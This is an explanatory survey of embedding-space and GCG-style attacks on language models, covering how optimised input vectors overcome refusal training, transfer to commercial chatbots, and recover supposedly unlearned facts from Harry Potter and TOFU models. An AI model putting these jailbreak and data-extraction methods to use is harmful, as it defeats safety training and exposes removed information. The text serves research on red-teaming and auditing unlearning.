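In the earlier example, a single input vector starts at $(0,0)$ and the loss at $(x,y)$ is $(x-1)^2+(y-1)^2$. With a step size of 0.5, signed gradient descent proceeds as follows.

| Position | Loss | Gradient | Signed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | (−2, −2) | (+0.5, +0.5) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | (−1, −1) | (+0.5, +0.5) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | none |

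Two steps bring the loss to zero, whereas the best single token, D at $(1,0)$, leaves it at 1. Reaching zero depends on the step size. With steps of 0.3, the vector would reach $(0.9, 0.9)$, overshoot to $(1.2, 1.2)$ and then alternate between the two, because signed steps do not shrink near the minimum.

GCG and the vector attack start from the same gradient, but GCG has to use it to estimate the effect of swapping in distant tokens, which is why it ranked C first. The vector attack can take a short step, over which the gradient is still fairly reliable, and then recompute it, so it doesn't need to test a batch of candidates.

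The vector search also has more possible solutions. Every sequence of tokens corresponds to a sequence of vectors, so the lowest loss achievable with vectors is never higher than the lowest achievable with the same number of tokens. Gradient descent may not find that lowest loss, because the loss of a real network has many local minima, but in practice the search is much easier than searching over tokens.

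### Rounding vectors to tokens

An obvious way to turn an optimised vector into text is to replace it with the nearest token. In the example, the token nearest to $(1,1)$ is D, and replacing the vector with D raises the loss from 0 back to 1. When Schwinn and colleagues tried this with their real vectors, the resulting text no longer worked as an attack.

Rounding fails because it discards the part of the vector that the optimisation produced. Each token has a region of the embedding space containing all the points closer to it than to any other token. Rounding sends every point in that region to the same token, but the network can respond very differently to different points within it.

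Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that vectors can make a model perform a task even when the words nearest to them have nothing to do with it. They trained vectors to make a frozen GPT-2 model perform five classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, while penalising distance from the embeddings of an irrelevant text. On four of the five tasks, the trained vectors were at most 2% less accurate than unrestricted ones, and rounding them to the nearest word embeddings gave an average word overlap of at least 94% with the irrelevant text. One set of vectors for rating film reviews rounded to a line of computer code.

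Khashabi and colleagues used the same 62 texts for all five tasks, so the text alone cannot determine which task the model performs. They started each search at the chosen text and kept the search close to it, so the experiment shows that such misleading vectors exist but not that they are typical.

The result of rounding also depends on the measure of closeness. Khashabi and colleagues chose the token with the highest dot product instead of the smallest distance. For the vector $(1,1)$, that token is C, and the loss would rise to 8.

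### Relaxed inputs that end as real tokens

Some methods use continuous optimisation but keep the input close enough to real tokens that it can become text at the end. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, assign a weight $p_v$ to every token $v$ of the vocabulary at each position. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the network receives a mixture of embeddings,

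$$x = \sum_{v} p_v E_v .$$

In the two-dimensional example, a mixture of one third C and two thirds the starting token gives exactly $(1,1)$, where the loss is zero. But converting the mixture into text means picking the token with the largest weight, which is the starting token, so the loss returns to 2.

Geisler and colleagues therefore correct the weights after every gradient step, using two projections. The first makes the weights non-negative and sum to 1 again, and sets many to exactly zero. The second, the entropy projection, pushes the mixture towards a single token using the quantity $1-\sum_v p_v^2$, which is zero only when one token has all the weight. The program then picks the token with the most weight at each position, computes the true loss of that text, and keeps the best text so far. In one run on Falcon-7B, the projections reduced the candidates at each position from about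 65,000 tokens to about ten.

On a test of refusal training with the chat model Vicuna, this method succeeded on 87% of prompts within 60 seconds, against 83% for GCG. With 25 prompts running in parallel, it completed 28.2 steps a second to GCG's 0.3. Geisler and colleagues claim an overall advantage of at most about ten times, so each GCG step must achieve considerably more than one of theirs. Speed alone is not enough, since an older relaxation called GBDA ran slightly faster but succeeded on only 40% of prompts. They still found real-token solutions much harder to reach than relaxed ones, and sometimes waited many steps for an improvement.

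Even a sequence of real tokens may be impossible to type, because the tokeniser can split its text into different tokens from those the search chose. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) handles this by converting the selected tokens to text and tokenising the text again. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for comparing attacks, tokenises the whole conversation together, because tokens can also merge where the suffix meets the surrounding text. In 3,000 GCG runs, this check found 2% more unreachable sequences than existing checks, and 94% of the runs contained some of them.

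### Cost, access and transfer

The table compares GCG with the unrestricted vector attack. The sizes are for twenty positions in the smallest Llama 2 model, and the times are averages across five models in *Soft Prompt Threats*.

| | GCG suffix | Optimised vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | About $10^{90}$ sequences of real tokens | 81,920 freely adjustable numbers |
| Use of the gradient | Shortlists token swaps, which the search then tests | Moves all vectors directly |
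| Time per attack | 1,332–1,405 seconds | 1.1–1.4 seconds |
| Access needed to find the input | Weights | Weights |
| Access needed to use it | Text entry | Direct control of the network's input |
| Transfer to text-only models | Possible | None directly |

Most of GCG's computation goes to testing candidates. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so a vector step takes about as much as three forward passes, while a GCG round with 128 candidates takes about as much as 131. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) calculates that, for large models, changing the amount of computation assumed for the backward pass alters the total for a GCG step by only about 1%.

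The thousandfold difference in time is partly due to vector attacks needing fewer steps. Schwinn and colleagues report that individual vectors obtained an affirmative response after nine steps on average, while GCG's original configuration runs for 500 rounds. If the timings reflect those counts, a GCG round took about 2.7 seconds and a vector step about 0.13, a twentyfold difference, and the smaller number of steps accounts for the rest. The vector times do appear to be times to first success, since attacks on the models with circuit breaking took hardly any longer despite an allowance of 2,000 steps instead of 200.

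The absolute times also depend on the hardware and the code. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) puts the default version of GCG at about two hours per prompt, more than five times the figure in *Soft Prompt Threats*. Optimising vectors is much faster by either estimate, which makes it practical to run a separate attack for each of hundreds of questions.

The main disadvantage of optimised vectors is that they work only where someone can feed them into the network. Commercial chatbots accept text, and a vector tuned for one model's embedding space has no particular meaning in another's. GCG suffixes do not have this restriction because they are text. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, suffixes found on open models succeeded on up to 84% of requests to the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but on only 2.1% of requests to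 Claude.

Schwinn and colleagues used universal vectors to overcome Llama 2's refusals, then asked the model to write text attacks for requests outside the optimisation set. The model composed these attacks itself rather than translating the vectors into text. With 200 attempts per request, the method succeeded on 43.6% of the requests, whereas the model without the vectors generally declined to write any attacks.

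Developers have also tried replacing text attacks with vectors when training models to resist manipulation. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) says this is because the search takes less computation. But in *SecPO* (2026), which concerns instructions hidden in a model's input, none of six versions of such training did better than training on fixed text examples. The hidden instructions succeeded in 2.2% to 7.0% of cases after training with vectors, compared with 1.8% after training with text. The paper's later experiments use only text attacks, partly because real attackers supply text.

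Poor transfer matters little in an audit of unlearning, because the auditor already has the weights and wants to know what they contain, whether or not a member of the public could use the same input.

### Prompt tuning

The technique of training input vectors for a frozen model began as a cheap alternative to fine-tuning. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, placed trainable vectors before the input of Google's T5 models. They optimised

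$$\Pr\nolimits_{\theta;\,\theta_P}(Y \mid [P; X]),$$

the probability of the correct output $Y$ given the vectors $P$ and the input $X$. The training changes only the numbers $\theta_P$ in the vectors and leaves the model's weights $\theta$ as they are. For the largest T5 model, with 11 billion weights, five vectors contain 20,480 numbers. At that size, prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, and even a single vector gave strong results.

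Lester and colleagues also looked up the tokens nearest to the trained vectors. A vector's neighbours often had related meanings, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the sequence as a whole was not readable. The names of the correct output categories frequently appeared among the neighbours, even when the vectors started from random values. They took this as a sign that the vectors were storing the expected outputs. Training can therefore put information about the target outputs into the input vectors.

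The embedding-space attack uses the same calculation as prompt tuning, but for a different purpose. Prompt tuning learns one set of vectors from a whole dataset so that the model performs a task well on new inputs, whereas an individual attack may use a single question and a target of a few words. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes such attacks as an extreme case of prompt tuning.

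### What the target contains

The update formula is the same for any target text, but the choice of target determines which information the optimisation can use. For example, an auditor might want to know whether an unlearned model still stores the names of Harry Potter's two best friends. Studies of hidden knowledge have used three kinds of target.

Plain GCG targets an affirmative start to the response. Schwinn and colleagues used "Sure, the answer is" for every question in TOFU. For their 55 Harry Potter questions, they had GPT-4 write an opening to suit each one, then checked by hand that none revealed the answer.

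**True answers to other questions** on the same subject can serve as training examples. The auditor might optimise universal vectors until the model correctly names Harry's godfather and the village near Hogwarts, then ask about his friends. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, used this design to measure how many facts the language model BERT had learned. For each type of fact, such as people's places of birth, they trained a few vectors on known examples and tested them on people not in those examples. The vectors reached 48.6% accuracy, compared with 42.2% for the best earlier prompts made of real tokens. *Soft Prompt Threats* includes a similar experiment, with vectors trained on 527 pairs of sentences from the first Harry Potter book and tested on 100 other pairs.

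Searches over real tokens can use such targets too, as enhanced GCG presumably did with its six training questions.

The optimisation target can be the true answer to the question, such as "Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger". The auditor must then know the answer in advance, and tests how hard it is to make the model produce it. Chen and colleagues optimise vectors separately for each question and double their number, up to 16, whenever the optimisation fails. They compare the number of vectors needed before and after unlearning, and count unlearning as effective if the answer has become harder to elicit.

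## What affirmative-start vectors recovered from unlearned models

If the vectors are optimised only to produce an affirmative start, a correct name that follows probably came from the model's weights. Schwinn and colleagues introduced this test in 2024, using it on the Harry Potter model and on Llama 2 models that had learned and then unlearned two of TOFU's fictional authors. Their results leave little doubt that the Harry Potter model still contained facts from the books. It is much less clear that an auditor needs optimised vectors to find those facts, and the TOFU scores are hard to interpret.

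### The Harry Potter questions

The 55 questions have short answers, and a response counts as correct if it contains the right keyword. The original Llama 2 model answered 19 questions correctly (34.5%), and the unlearned model answered 2 (3.6%). With universal vectors, the unlearned model answered up to 17 correctly (30.9%), which Schwinn and colleagues describe as close to the original.

Some of the recovered answers are very specific. When asked for the name of Harry's godfather, the unlearned model brought up *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel J. K. Rowling wrote as Robert Galbraith. With an optimised vector, it named Sirius Black. Its answer about Harry's magical sport changed from "Questing" to Quidditch. In another case, the model rambled about three-headed dogs in the second and third books before naming Fluffy, which the keyword test also counts as a success.

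The figure of 17 comes from the multi-layer attack, which decodes a separate text from each of the model's 32 layers. The first preprint of *Soft Prompt Threats* also gives the results for the model's ordinary output, which the published version leaves out. The table shows how many of the 55 questions the unlearned model answered correctly at least once.

| Vectors | Last layer only | All 32 layers |
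|---|---|---|
| 1 individual | 11 (20.0%) | 14 (25.5%) |
| 5 individual | 9 (16.4%) | 12 (21.8%) |
| 20 individual | 8 (14.5%) | 11 (20.0%) |
| 1 universal | 14 (25.5%) | 17 (30.9%) |
| 5 universal | 14 (25.5%) | 17 (30.9%) |
| 20 universal | 9 (16.4%) | 14 (25.5%) |

For comparison, Schwinn and colleagues ran two older attacks by Patil, Hase and Bansal that look for the answer in the intermediate layers without changing the question. The head projection attack collects the highest-scoring tokens at those layers, and it recovered 4 answers. The probability delta attack collects the tokens whose probability changes most from one layer to the next, and it recovered 5. Reading the intermediate layers therefore explains only a small part of the vectors' results.

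### One success in many attempts

The 17 questions are not comparable with the original model's 19, because the two numbers count different things. The vector results use a measure that Schwinn and colleagues call the cumulative success rate. For $n$ questions it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i,$$

where $\delta_i$ is 1 if at least one of the responses to question $i$ contains the correct answer, and 0 if none does. They argue that sensitive information should not come out even after repeated attempts, which is a sensible standard for privacy. But the original model's 19 correct answers, and the unlearned model's 2, come from one response per question.

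The number of attempts used to get the vector results is unclear. The main text gives 20, spaced evenly over the optimisation, but the appendix describes a check after each of 100 steps. The multi-layer attack multiplies either number by 32, giving 640 or 3,200 texts per question in which the keyword could appear.

Repeated attempts can greatly raise a score. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $m$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^m$. If $p$ is 3.6%, this chance is 52% after 20 attempts and 97% after 100. Real questions differ in difficulty, and successive vectors from one optimisation are far from independent, so actual scores rise more slowly.

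In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on TOFU without optimised vectors. They used Llama-3.2-1B, a newer and smaller model than Llama 2, and a forget set of 20 authors. They sampled 200 answers to each question, had another model judge whether each answer implied the true one, and calculated the chance of at least one success in a given number of samples. The table shows this chance as a percentage. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO that balances forgetting and retention differently.

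| Model | 1 sample | 4 samples | 16 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8 | 52.7 | 72.3 | 88.6 |
| Reference model | 16.9 | 30.8 | 44.7 | 62.2 |
| Gradient difference | 26.1 | 47.3 | 65.3 | 83.5 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 38.6 | 55.8 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 23.8 | 37.3 | 55.2 |

The reference model was never trained on the 20 authors, yet it scores higher with 16 attempts than the original model does with one. A cumulative score therefore means little unless it is compared with a reference model's score after the same number of attempts. By this comparison, the models unlearned with gradient difference and NPO do show residual knowledge, because they score above the reference model throughout. Reisizadeh and colleagues also treat the BLUR-NPO model's rising score as leakage, but it stays below the reference model's score, so it is not evidence that the model retains more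 knowledge than one never trained on the authors.

One question in the tests on news articles was which number would replace 666 on the bus route to Hel, in Poland. A model trained without the article produced the correct number, 669, by a lucky guess in at least one of 64 samples.

Lucky guesses are less of a problem for the Harry Potter questions, since a model that knew nothing of the books would be very unlikely to produce "Sirius Black" in a hundred attempts. The comparison with the original model is still unfair, because the original would almost certainly have answered more than 19 questions if given as many attempts as the unlearned model.

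### How much the vectors add

Schwinn and colleagues also tested repeated sampling on the Harry Potter model without a vector. They asked each question 100 times and drew each token at random from the ten most likely, instead of always taking the top one. A setting called temperature controls how evenly probability is spread across those ten tokens. At the best temperature, at least one of the 100 answers was correct for 27.8% of the questions, or about 15.

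This is one question more than the best vectors achieved on the last layer, and two fewer than with all 32 layers. With only 55 questions, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Schwinn and colleagues also chose the best temperature, and the best type and number of vectors, using the same questions on which they report results, so both results are somewhat inflated.

Together, the two methods reached 38.2%, or 21 questions, about six more than sampling alone. The published description doesn't explain how the methods were combined. If the figure pools two separate runs, with 17 successes from vectors and 15 from sampling, then both methods recovered 11 of the questions, only the vectors recovered six, and only sampling recovered four. Another hundred ordinary samples might also have recovered some of those six. In the TOFU experiment by Reisizadeh and colleagues, doubling the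 number of samples from 64 to 128 raised the NPO model's score by about five percentage points, which would be roughly three more questions on a set of 55.

When the optimised vectors triggered the affirmative opening, they produced correct answers between two and three times as often per attempt as sampling did. The preprint of *Soft Prompt Threats* reports that 9.7% of their answers were correct, compared with an average of 3.6% of the sampled answers, which was no better than the unlearned model's ordinary answers. The 9.7% excludes vectors that failed to trigger the opening. Sampling succeeded because it occasionally answered a minority of the questions correctly. It produced about two correct answers per round of 55 questions, spread over 15 questions, so each of those 15 was answered correctly roughly once in eight attempts.

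Even this advantage may not come from the vectors alone, because the test program also supplies the affirmative opening. An opening such as "Certainly, Harry's two best friends are" already makes an evasive reply unlikely and may be enough to produce some names. Schwinn and colleagues report no run with the openings but without the vectors, so how much the vectors contribute on their own is unknown.

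Sampling recovers about as many answers as the attack without any optimised input. No vector could have supplied the names, so the Harry Potter model must have kept these facts in its weights, and ordinary questions sometimes elicit them. Sampling also needs no gradients, so an auditor without access to the weights could run the same test.

### Questions outside the optimisation

Schwinn and colleagues also tested universal vectors on questions they had not used for optimisation. The percentages they report fit a split of 13 questions for optimisation and 42 for testing. A single vector recovered 12 of the 42 answers (28.6%) with all layers and 10 (23.8%) with the last layer alone. When they optimised on about half of the questions, the vector recovered only 5 of the other 28 with all layers. This drop could easily be chance rather than an effect of using more training questions, because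 the two test sets differ and are very small.

When the target contains an answer, held-out questions are essential for showing whether the vector does more than reproduce it. Here the openings contain no answers, even for the training questions. The experiment also shows that a vector does not have to fit the wording of one question. It helps with other questions about the books, perhaps by weakening the tendency to give generic replies that Eldan and Russinovich had trained into the model.

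### Why more vectors recovered less

In the Harry Potter experiments, twenty vectors recovered less than one vector did, even though they gave the optimisation twenty times as many numbers to adjust. The number of questions recovered fell from 14 to 11 with individual vectors and from 17 to 14 with universal vectors. On the 42 unseen questions, the last-layer result fell from 10 to 3.

Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The loss depends only on the opening, so once the opening is likely, further optimisation can lower the loss only by making it more likely still. This doesn't help the model produce the name that follows, and it has no practical use because the test program writes the opening anyway. But the vectors remain in the input while the model writes its answer, and if optimisation has pushed them far from where they started, they can disturb the rest of the text.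 Using more vectors gives the optimisation more ways to fit the opening even if this makes the text after it worse.

The same account explains why universal vectors did better than individual ones, which can adapt to the quirks of a single opening. Schwinn and colleagues also found that text tended to be less fluent, and answers less often correct, when the vectors had moved further. This is only a correlation, and vectors may also move further on questions that are hard for other reasons.

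In the refusal experiments in the preprint of *Soft Prompt Threats*, a reply counted as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. On Llama 2, the success rate of individual vectors rose from 89.4% with one vector to 100% with twenty. In the Harry Potter experiment, by contrast, the reply had to contain a correct fact, and extra vectors reduced the number of correct answers in every row of the table, though only by three to five questions out of 55. An auditor therefore can't take a very low loss, or a perfectly affirmative answer, as a sign that the attack is working.

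### Made-up answers

Almost any natural continuation of "Indeed, the village is named" is a name, whether or not the model knows the right one. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether aiming for an affirmative response leads to more made-up answers.

Made-up answers don't inflate the Harry Potter score much, because a wrong name does not match the keyword. Even with vectors that triggered the opening, more than nine in ten responses did not contain the correct answer. Someone attacking an unlearned model to find a stranger's address would get many confident answers and have no obvious way to pick out the true one. The method is better suited to auditing than to stealing information, because an auditor who has the forget set can check the answers against it.

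### Word overlap on TOFU

On TOFU, made-up answers can raise the score directly because it measures word overlap. Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on TOFU's fictional authors, then used gradient ascent or gradient difference to make it unlearn the 40 questions in the smallest forget set. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores with and without an attack.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Individual vectors | Universal vectors | Universal vectors, unseen questions |
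|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.28 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.50–0.53 | 0.46–0.51 |
| Gradient difference | 0.26 | 0.51–0.53 | 0.52–0.54 | 0.48–0.52 |

ROUGE-1 counts the words that a response shares with the correct answer, regardless of their order. If they share $c$ words, recall is $c$ divided by the length of the correct answer, and precision is $c$ divided by the length of the response. The F1 score combines the two as

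$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{\text{length of response} + \text{length of correct answer}}.$$

One TOFU question is "What genre of books does Carmen Montenegro predominantly write in?" The correct answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." Reisizadeh and colleagues give the example of a model that answers with the same sentence but says "fantasy" instead. That answer contains eight of the ten words in the correct answer, so its recall is 0.8 even though the genre is wrong. Repeating the question would match six of the ten words and score 0.6, higher than any score in the table. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore judge TOFU answers by whether they imply the true answer.

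*Soft Prompt Threats* and its appendices don't give the model's score before unlearning or the score of a model never trained on TOFU, both of which would help to interpret the increase. The closest substitutes come from Maini and colleagues, who reported scores of 0.36 for Llama 2 before any TOFU training and 0.98 after fine-tuning. They used ROUGE-L recall, which counts shared words only if they appear in the same order. ROUGE-1 recall can't be lower on the same texts, so a model not trained on TOFU would probably score at least 0.36 on that measure too.

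Before the attack, the unlearned models therefore scored lower than a model with no knowledge of the authors. This is common after unlearning. In *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), several methods scored far below the retrained model on TOFU because their answers were mostly nonsense. *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) accordingly uses the retrained model's ROUGE score as the goal, rather than zero. The first part of the increase under attack, from about 0.27 to 0.36, could come simply from the model writing sensible sentences again.

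The rest of the increase might reflect recovered facts, but it might also reflect the style of the answers. Fine-tuning on TOFU teaches a model to answer in full sentences that repeat the question, which an untrained model doesn't do, and this raises word overlap. The scores also hardly vary with the unlearning method, the number of vectors or whether the optimisation had used the question. We would expect this if most of the overlap came from fluent repetition, although it doesn't prove that it did. Good results on unseen questions are not surprising either, because every TOFU question has the same target, and a vector that produces "Sure, the answer is" for ten questions is likely to do so for the other thirty.

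It is also unclear what the scores measure. Both versions of the paper define the cumulative ROUGE score as the minimum over a set of responses. Taken literally, this means that even the worst response to a question shared about half its words with the correct answer on average, which would be surprisingly consistent. But a cumulative measure is meant to capture the most revealing response, which would be the maximum. If the reported scores are maximums, the attack had 20 or 100 chances to produce a good match. The appendix also gives the best score on unseen questions as 0.41, while its table lists 0.52. On this evidence, the vectors made the unlearned models' answers more like the correct ones, but the scores don't show how many facts about the two authors came back.

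### Completing sentences from the book

The last experiment used sentence pairs from the first Harry Potter book to test Llama-3-8B, which had not undergone unlearning. Schwinn and colleagues told the model which book the text came from, gave it the first sentence of a pair, and optimised a universal vector on the 527 training pairs to make the next sentence more likely. On the 100 test pairs, the average ROUGE-1 F1 score rose from 0.11 to 0.22. They conclude that the vector can extract training data.

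The target here is the true text, so the vector could learn general features of the book's sentences, such as their usual length, the style of the dialogue and the names of the main characters. These would help with the 100 test sentences even if the model had memorised none of them.

Shorter answers alone could produce an increase of this size. As an invented example, suppose the true sentence has 15 words. A model that writes 100 words and matches six of them gets an F1 score of $12/115$, or 0.10. If the vector makes it stop after 15 words, and only three of them match, the score is $6/30$, or 0.20. The score nearly doubles even though the model matches half as many words. Schwinn and colleagues do not report the answer lengths needed to rule out this effect.

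Verbatim recall would score far higher than 0.22. Llama 3 may well have memorised parts of such a widely copied book, and the vector may have helped recover some of them. Long runs of exactly matching words would be much better evidence of that than average word overlap. Running the same test on a similar book published after the model's training would show how much of the improvement comes from style.

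### Newer models and unlearning methods

Several recent studies test newer models and unlearning methods with other attacks. *REBEL* (2026) uses an evolutionary search to improve ordinary text prompts over many rounds. On TOFU's largest forget set, which has 400 questions, it recovered 60% of the answers from a model unlearned with SimNPO. Leakage from a model unlearned with gradient difference rose only from 1.75% to 8.25%, or from 7 questions to 33. In the experiments by Reisizadeh and colleagues, however, the gradient difference model leaked almost as much as the original. The models and the scoring differ, but these results suggest that the unlearning method is a poor guide to how thoroughly a particular model has forgotten. Searching over many prompts also has the same problem as repeated sampling, since a model never trained on the forget set would get some answers right too.

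*BLADE* (2026) presents a newer unlearning method and tests it on Llama 3.2 models with paraphrased questions, jailbreak templates and GCG suffixes. The method resisted these attacks as well as its competitors, or better, but did worse when the attacker could train the model on the forget set again. Neither result shows whether the knowledge was gone, because GCG often misses knowledge that is still there and training on the forget set can put the facts back.

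In their 2026 survey, Shankar and colleagues list embedding-space attacks among the ways to recover hidden knowledge. They also point out that no standard benchmark tests unlearned models against attackers who have the weights and adapt to the unlearning method. WMDP++ has since partly met this need with enhanced GCG, but none of its three attacks uses optimised vectors.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that optimised prompts can themselves carry information from the forget set. In 2025, Chen and colleagues attacked the Harry Potter model and TOFU models with vectors optimised to produce complete answers, so their experiments are not replications of the affirmative-start results.

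## How much text a vector can carry by itself

If the optimisation target is a complete answer, gradient descent could write that answer into the vectors, and the model's weights would only have to decode it. Whether this is a realistic worry depends on how much text a vector can hold. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) measured this in models that had not undergone unlearning, and found that one vector can make a model reproduce several pages of text, including text the model has never seen.

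### One vector for one text

The experiment applies prompt tuning to one text at a time. Each text gets its own vector, placed in front of it and optimised until the model assigns a high probability to every token of the text.

The size of the vector sets an upper limit on what it can hold. A vector of $d$ numbers, each stored in $b$ bits, can take $2^{db}$ different values. If the model always picks the most likely token, each value leads to one text. With a vocabulary $V$ there are $|V|^L$ possible texts of $L$ tokens, so the vector can only have a value for each of them if

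$$L \le \frac{d \times b}{\log_2 |V|}.$$

In the smallest Llama 3.2 model, an embedding has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so one token carries at most 16.97 bits, and an embedding can carry about 1,931 tokens at most. Llama-3.1-8B has embeddings twice as long, which doubles the limit to about 3,862 tokens.

This limit applies to arbitrary text. A vector could trigger a much longer passage if the model could already predict most of it, for example because it had memorised a famous speech. The formula also gives only the vector's maximum capacity, and a model trained on one token per vector might be unable to use most of it.

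### Information gain

Counting tokens is a poor way to measure what the vector contributes, because a model can guess many words of an ordinary text from the words before them. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also count bits. They add up the cross-entropy of all the tokens in a text, using base-2 logarithms, to get a total $H$. The information gain is the amount by which the vector reduces this total:

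$$C_H = H_{\text{without vector}} - H_{\text{with vector}}.$$

A token with probability 1/8 takes three bits to encode. If the vector raises that probability to 1/2, the token takes one bit, a gain of two bits.

Each model had a roughly constant capacity in bits. The vector reproduced a text perfectly if the text's cross-entropy was below that capacity, and otherwise reduced the cross-entropy by about that amount. With a capacity of 4,800 bits, for instance, the vector would reproduce a 3,000-bit text in full but leave about 1,200 bits of uncertainty in a 6,000-bit text.

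The table gives the longest text that each model reproduced with at least 99% of tokens correct, followed by the average information gain.

| Model | Old books | New fan fiction | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 tokens, 396 bits | 80 tokens, 378 bits | 65 tokens, 501 bits |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 tokens, 793 bits | 192 tokens, 777 bits | 139 tokens, 1,108 bits |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 tokens, 2,120 bits | 512 tokens, 2,214 bits | 316 tokens, 2,265 bits |
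| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 tokens, 4,866 bits | 1,568 tokens, 4,769 bits | 792 tokens, 4,541 bits |

For Llama-3.1-8B, a vector reproduced about twice as many tokens of book text as of random words, but the gain in bits was nearly the same. Ordinary prose takes fewer bits per token, so the same capacity covers more of it. The random texts are lists of dictionary words, many of which the tokeniser splits into several tokens, so they are slightly easier to predict than random tokens. But a model cannot predict which word comes next in such a list, so nearly all the information about the sequence must have come from the vector.

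A vector for Llama-3.1-8B contains 65,536 bits, and the information gain was only about 7% of that, so the vector is an inefficient way to store text. Kuratov and colleagues calculate that it takes up somewhat more disk space than the 1,568 tokens of plain text it reproduces.

The amount of text a model can reproduce grows nearly in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors. Kuratov and colleagues extrapolate that Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce *The Hobbit*, which has about 120,000 tokens, from 128 vectors.

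### Old books and new fan fiction

The most important comparison for an audit of unlearning is between the first two columns of the table. The old books come from PG-19, a collection of Project Gutenberg texts that was part of the training data of the Pythia models and probably of the Llama models too. The fan fiction consists of 21 long stories, some set in the world of Harry Potter, that were published after October 2024, too late to be in any of the models' training data.

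Kuratov and colleagues found no sign that earlier exposure made a text easier to reproduce, which would have given the books an advantage over the fan fiction. The longest book and fan fiction texts reproduced were the same length for three of the four models in the table, and for Pythia-1.4B the fan fiction did slightly better. They tested only a few fixed lengths, which could hide a modest difference, but the information gains also differ by only a few per cent, well within the variation between texts.

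However, a model may train on a book without memorising any particular page of it, and this was probably true of the passages in the experiment. A memorised passage would have a very low cross-entropy even without the vector, so the vector would need to supply only a few bits. The comparison therefore shows that a model can reproduce a text from a vector without having stored the text, but it doesn't rule out that vectors can also draw on memorised text.

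### Reproducing the text exactly

Kuratov and colleagues' 99% figures come from scoring each token with the true preceding text already in the input. In free generation, the model has to continue from its own output, so a single early mistake can make everything after it wrong. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found that the remaining errors tend to fall near the start, where they affect the most text. In one set of runs on three Llama models, about 99% of tokens were correct when the true preceding text was supplied, but the first or second token was almost always wrong. In free generation, fewer than one token in 200 was correct.

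In a different comparison, vectors for 1,568-token texts on Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.96% when the true text was in the input and 40% when the model generated freely. The standard deviation in free generation was 49 percentage points, close to the mathematical maximum for an average of 40%, so the vectors must have reproduced some texts almost completely and others hardly at all.

Tarasov and colleagues avoid the problem by lengthening the text gradually. They optimise the vector until the model produces the first token, then add one token at a time, continuing each time from the current vector. They stop when they cannot get the model to reproduce the longer text perfectly within a fixed number of steps. Because every token must be the model's top choice at each stage, the model also produces exactly this text when it generates freely.

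On 50 passages from old books, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1,438 tokens on average in this way, with a standard deviation of 380. An earlier run on ten passages gave 1,064. Both runs confirm that a vector can carry more than a thousand tokens, and that the failures in free generation came mostly from the optimisation. A better search might increase the amount, since confining the vector to a smaller set of directions raised the average to 1,697 tokens.

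The gradual procedure also shows how many optimisation steps each token needs. Tokens that were less probable under the model tended to need more steps. The rank correlation between a token's improbability and the number of steps was between 0.44 and 0.59 for four models, and it was positive in all 50 texts for each model.

In another experiment, Tarasov and colleagues put 128 to 1,024 tokens of ordinary text between the vector and the passage to be reproduced. The smaller model they used, SmolLM2-1.7B, reproduced about 360 tokens whatever the length of the added text, compared with 335 without it. Visible text in the prompt evidently doesn't use up the vector's capacity, which is relevant to attacks that combine a vector with a question.

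### How the vector acts on the model

Tarasov and colleagues argue that a vector that reproduces a page of text merely pushes the network into producing the right tokens one after another, rather than holding a compact summary that the model can interpret. They call this brittle steering.

They first tested how the vectors affect other abilities. For each question in two multiple-choice benchmarks, they optimised a vector to reproduce the question's text and placed it before that text. A vector that carried the text's meaning in a form the model could use should have done no harm, but the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 62% to 41% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage, and from 64% to 43% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Guessing would score 25% on both. On a third benchmark, where the model had to write its answer, accuracy fell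 almost to zero, while a random vector did little damage.

To find out where the damage occurs, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the vector in different sets of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. Attention is the operation that brings information from earlier positions into the computation at a token. Blocking it in only the first several layers restored HellaSwag accuracy to normal, but also progressively destroyed the model's ability to reproduce the text. When the researchers started from the last layer and worked backwards, accuracy stayed low until the block reached the early layers.

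The vector therefore has its effect early in the network, where the same interactions both reproduce the text and disrupt other tasks. Attention to the vector is strongest in later layers, but blocking any one of those layers made little difference to either result. Two other models behaved in the same way.

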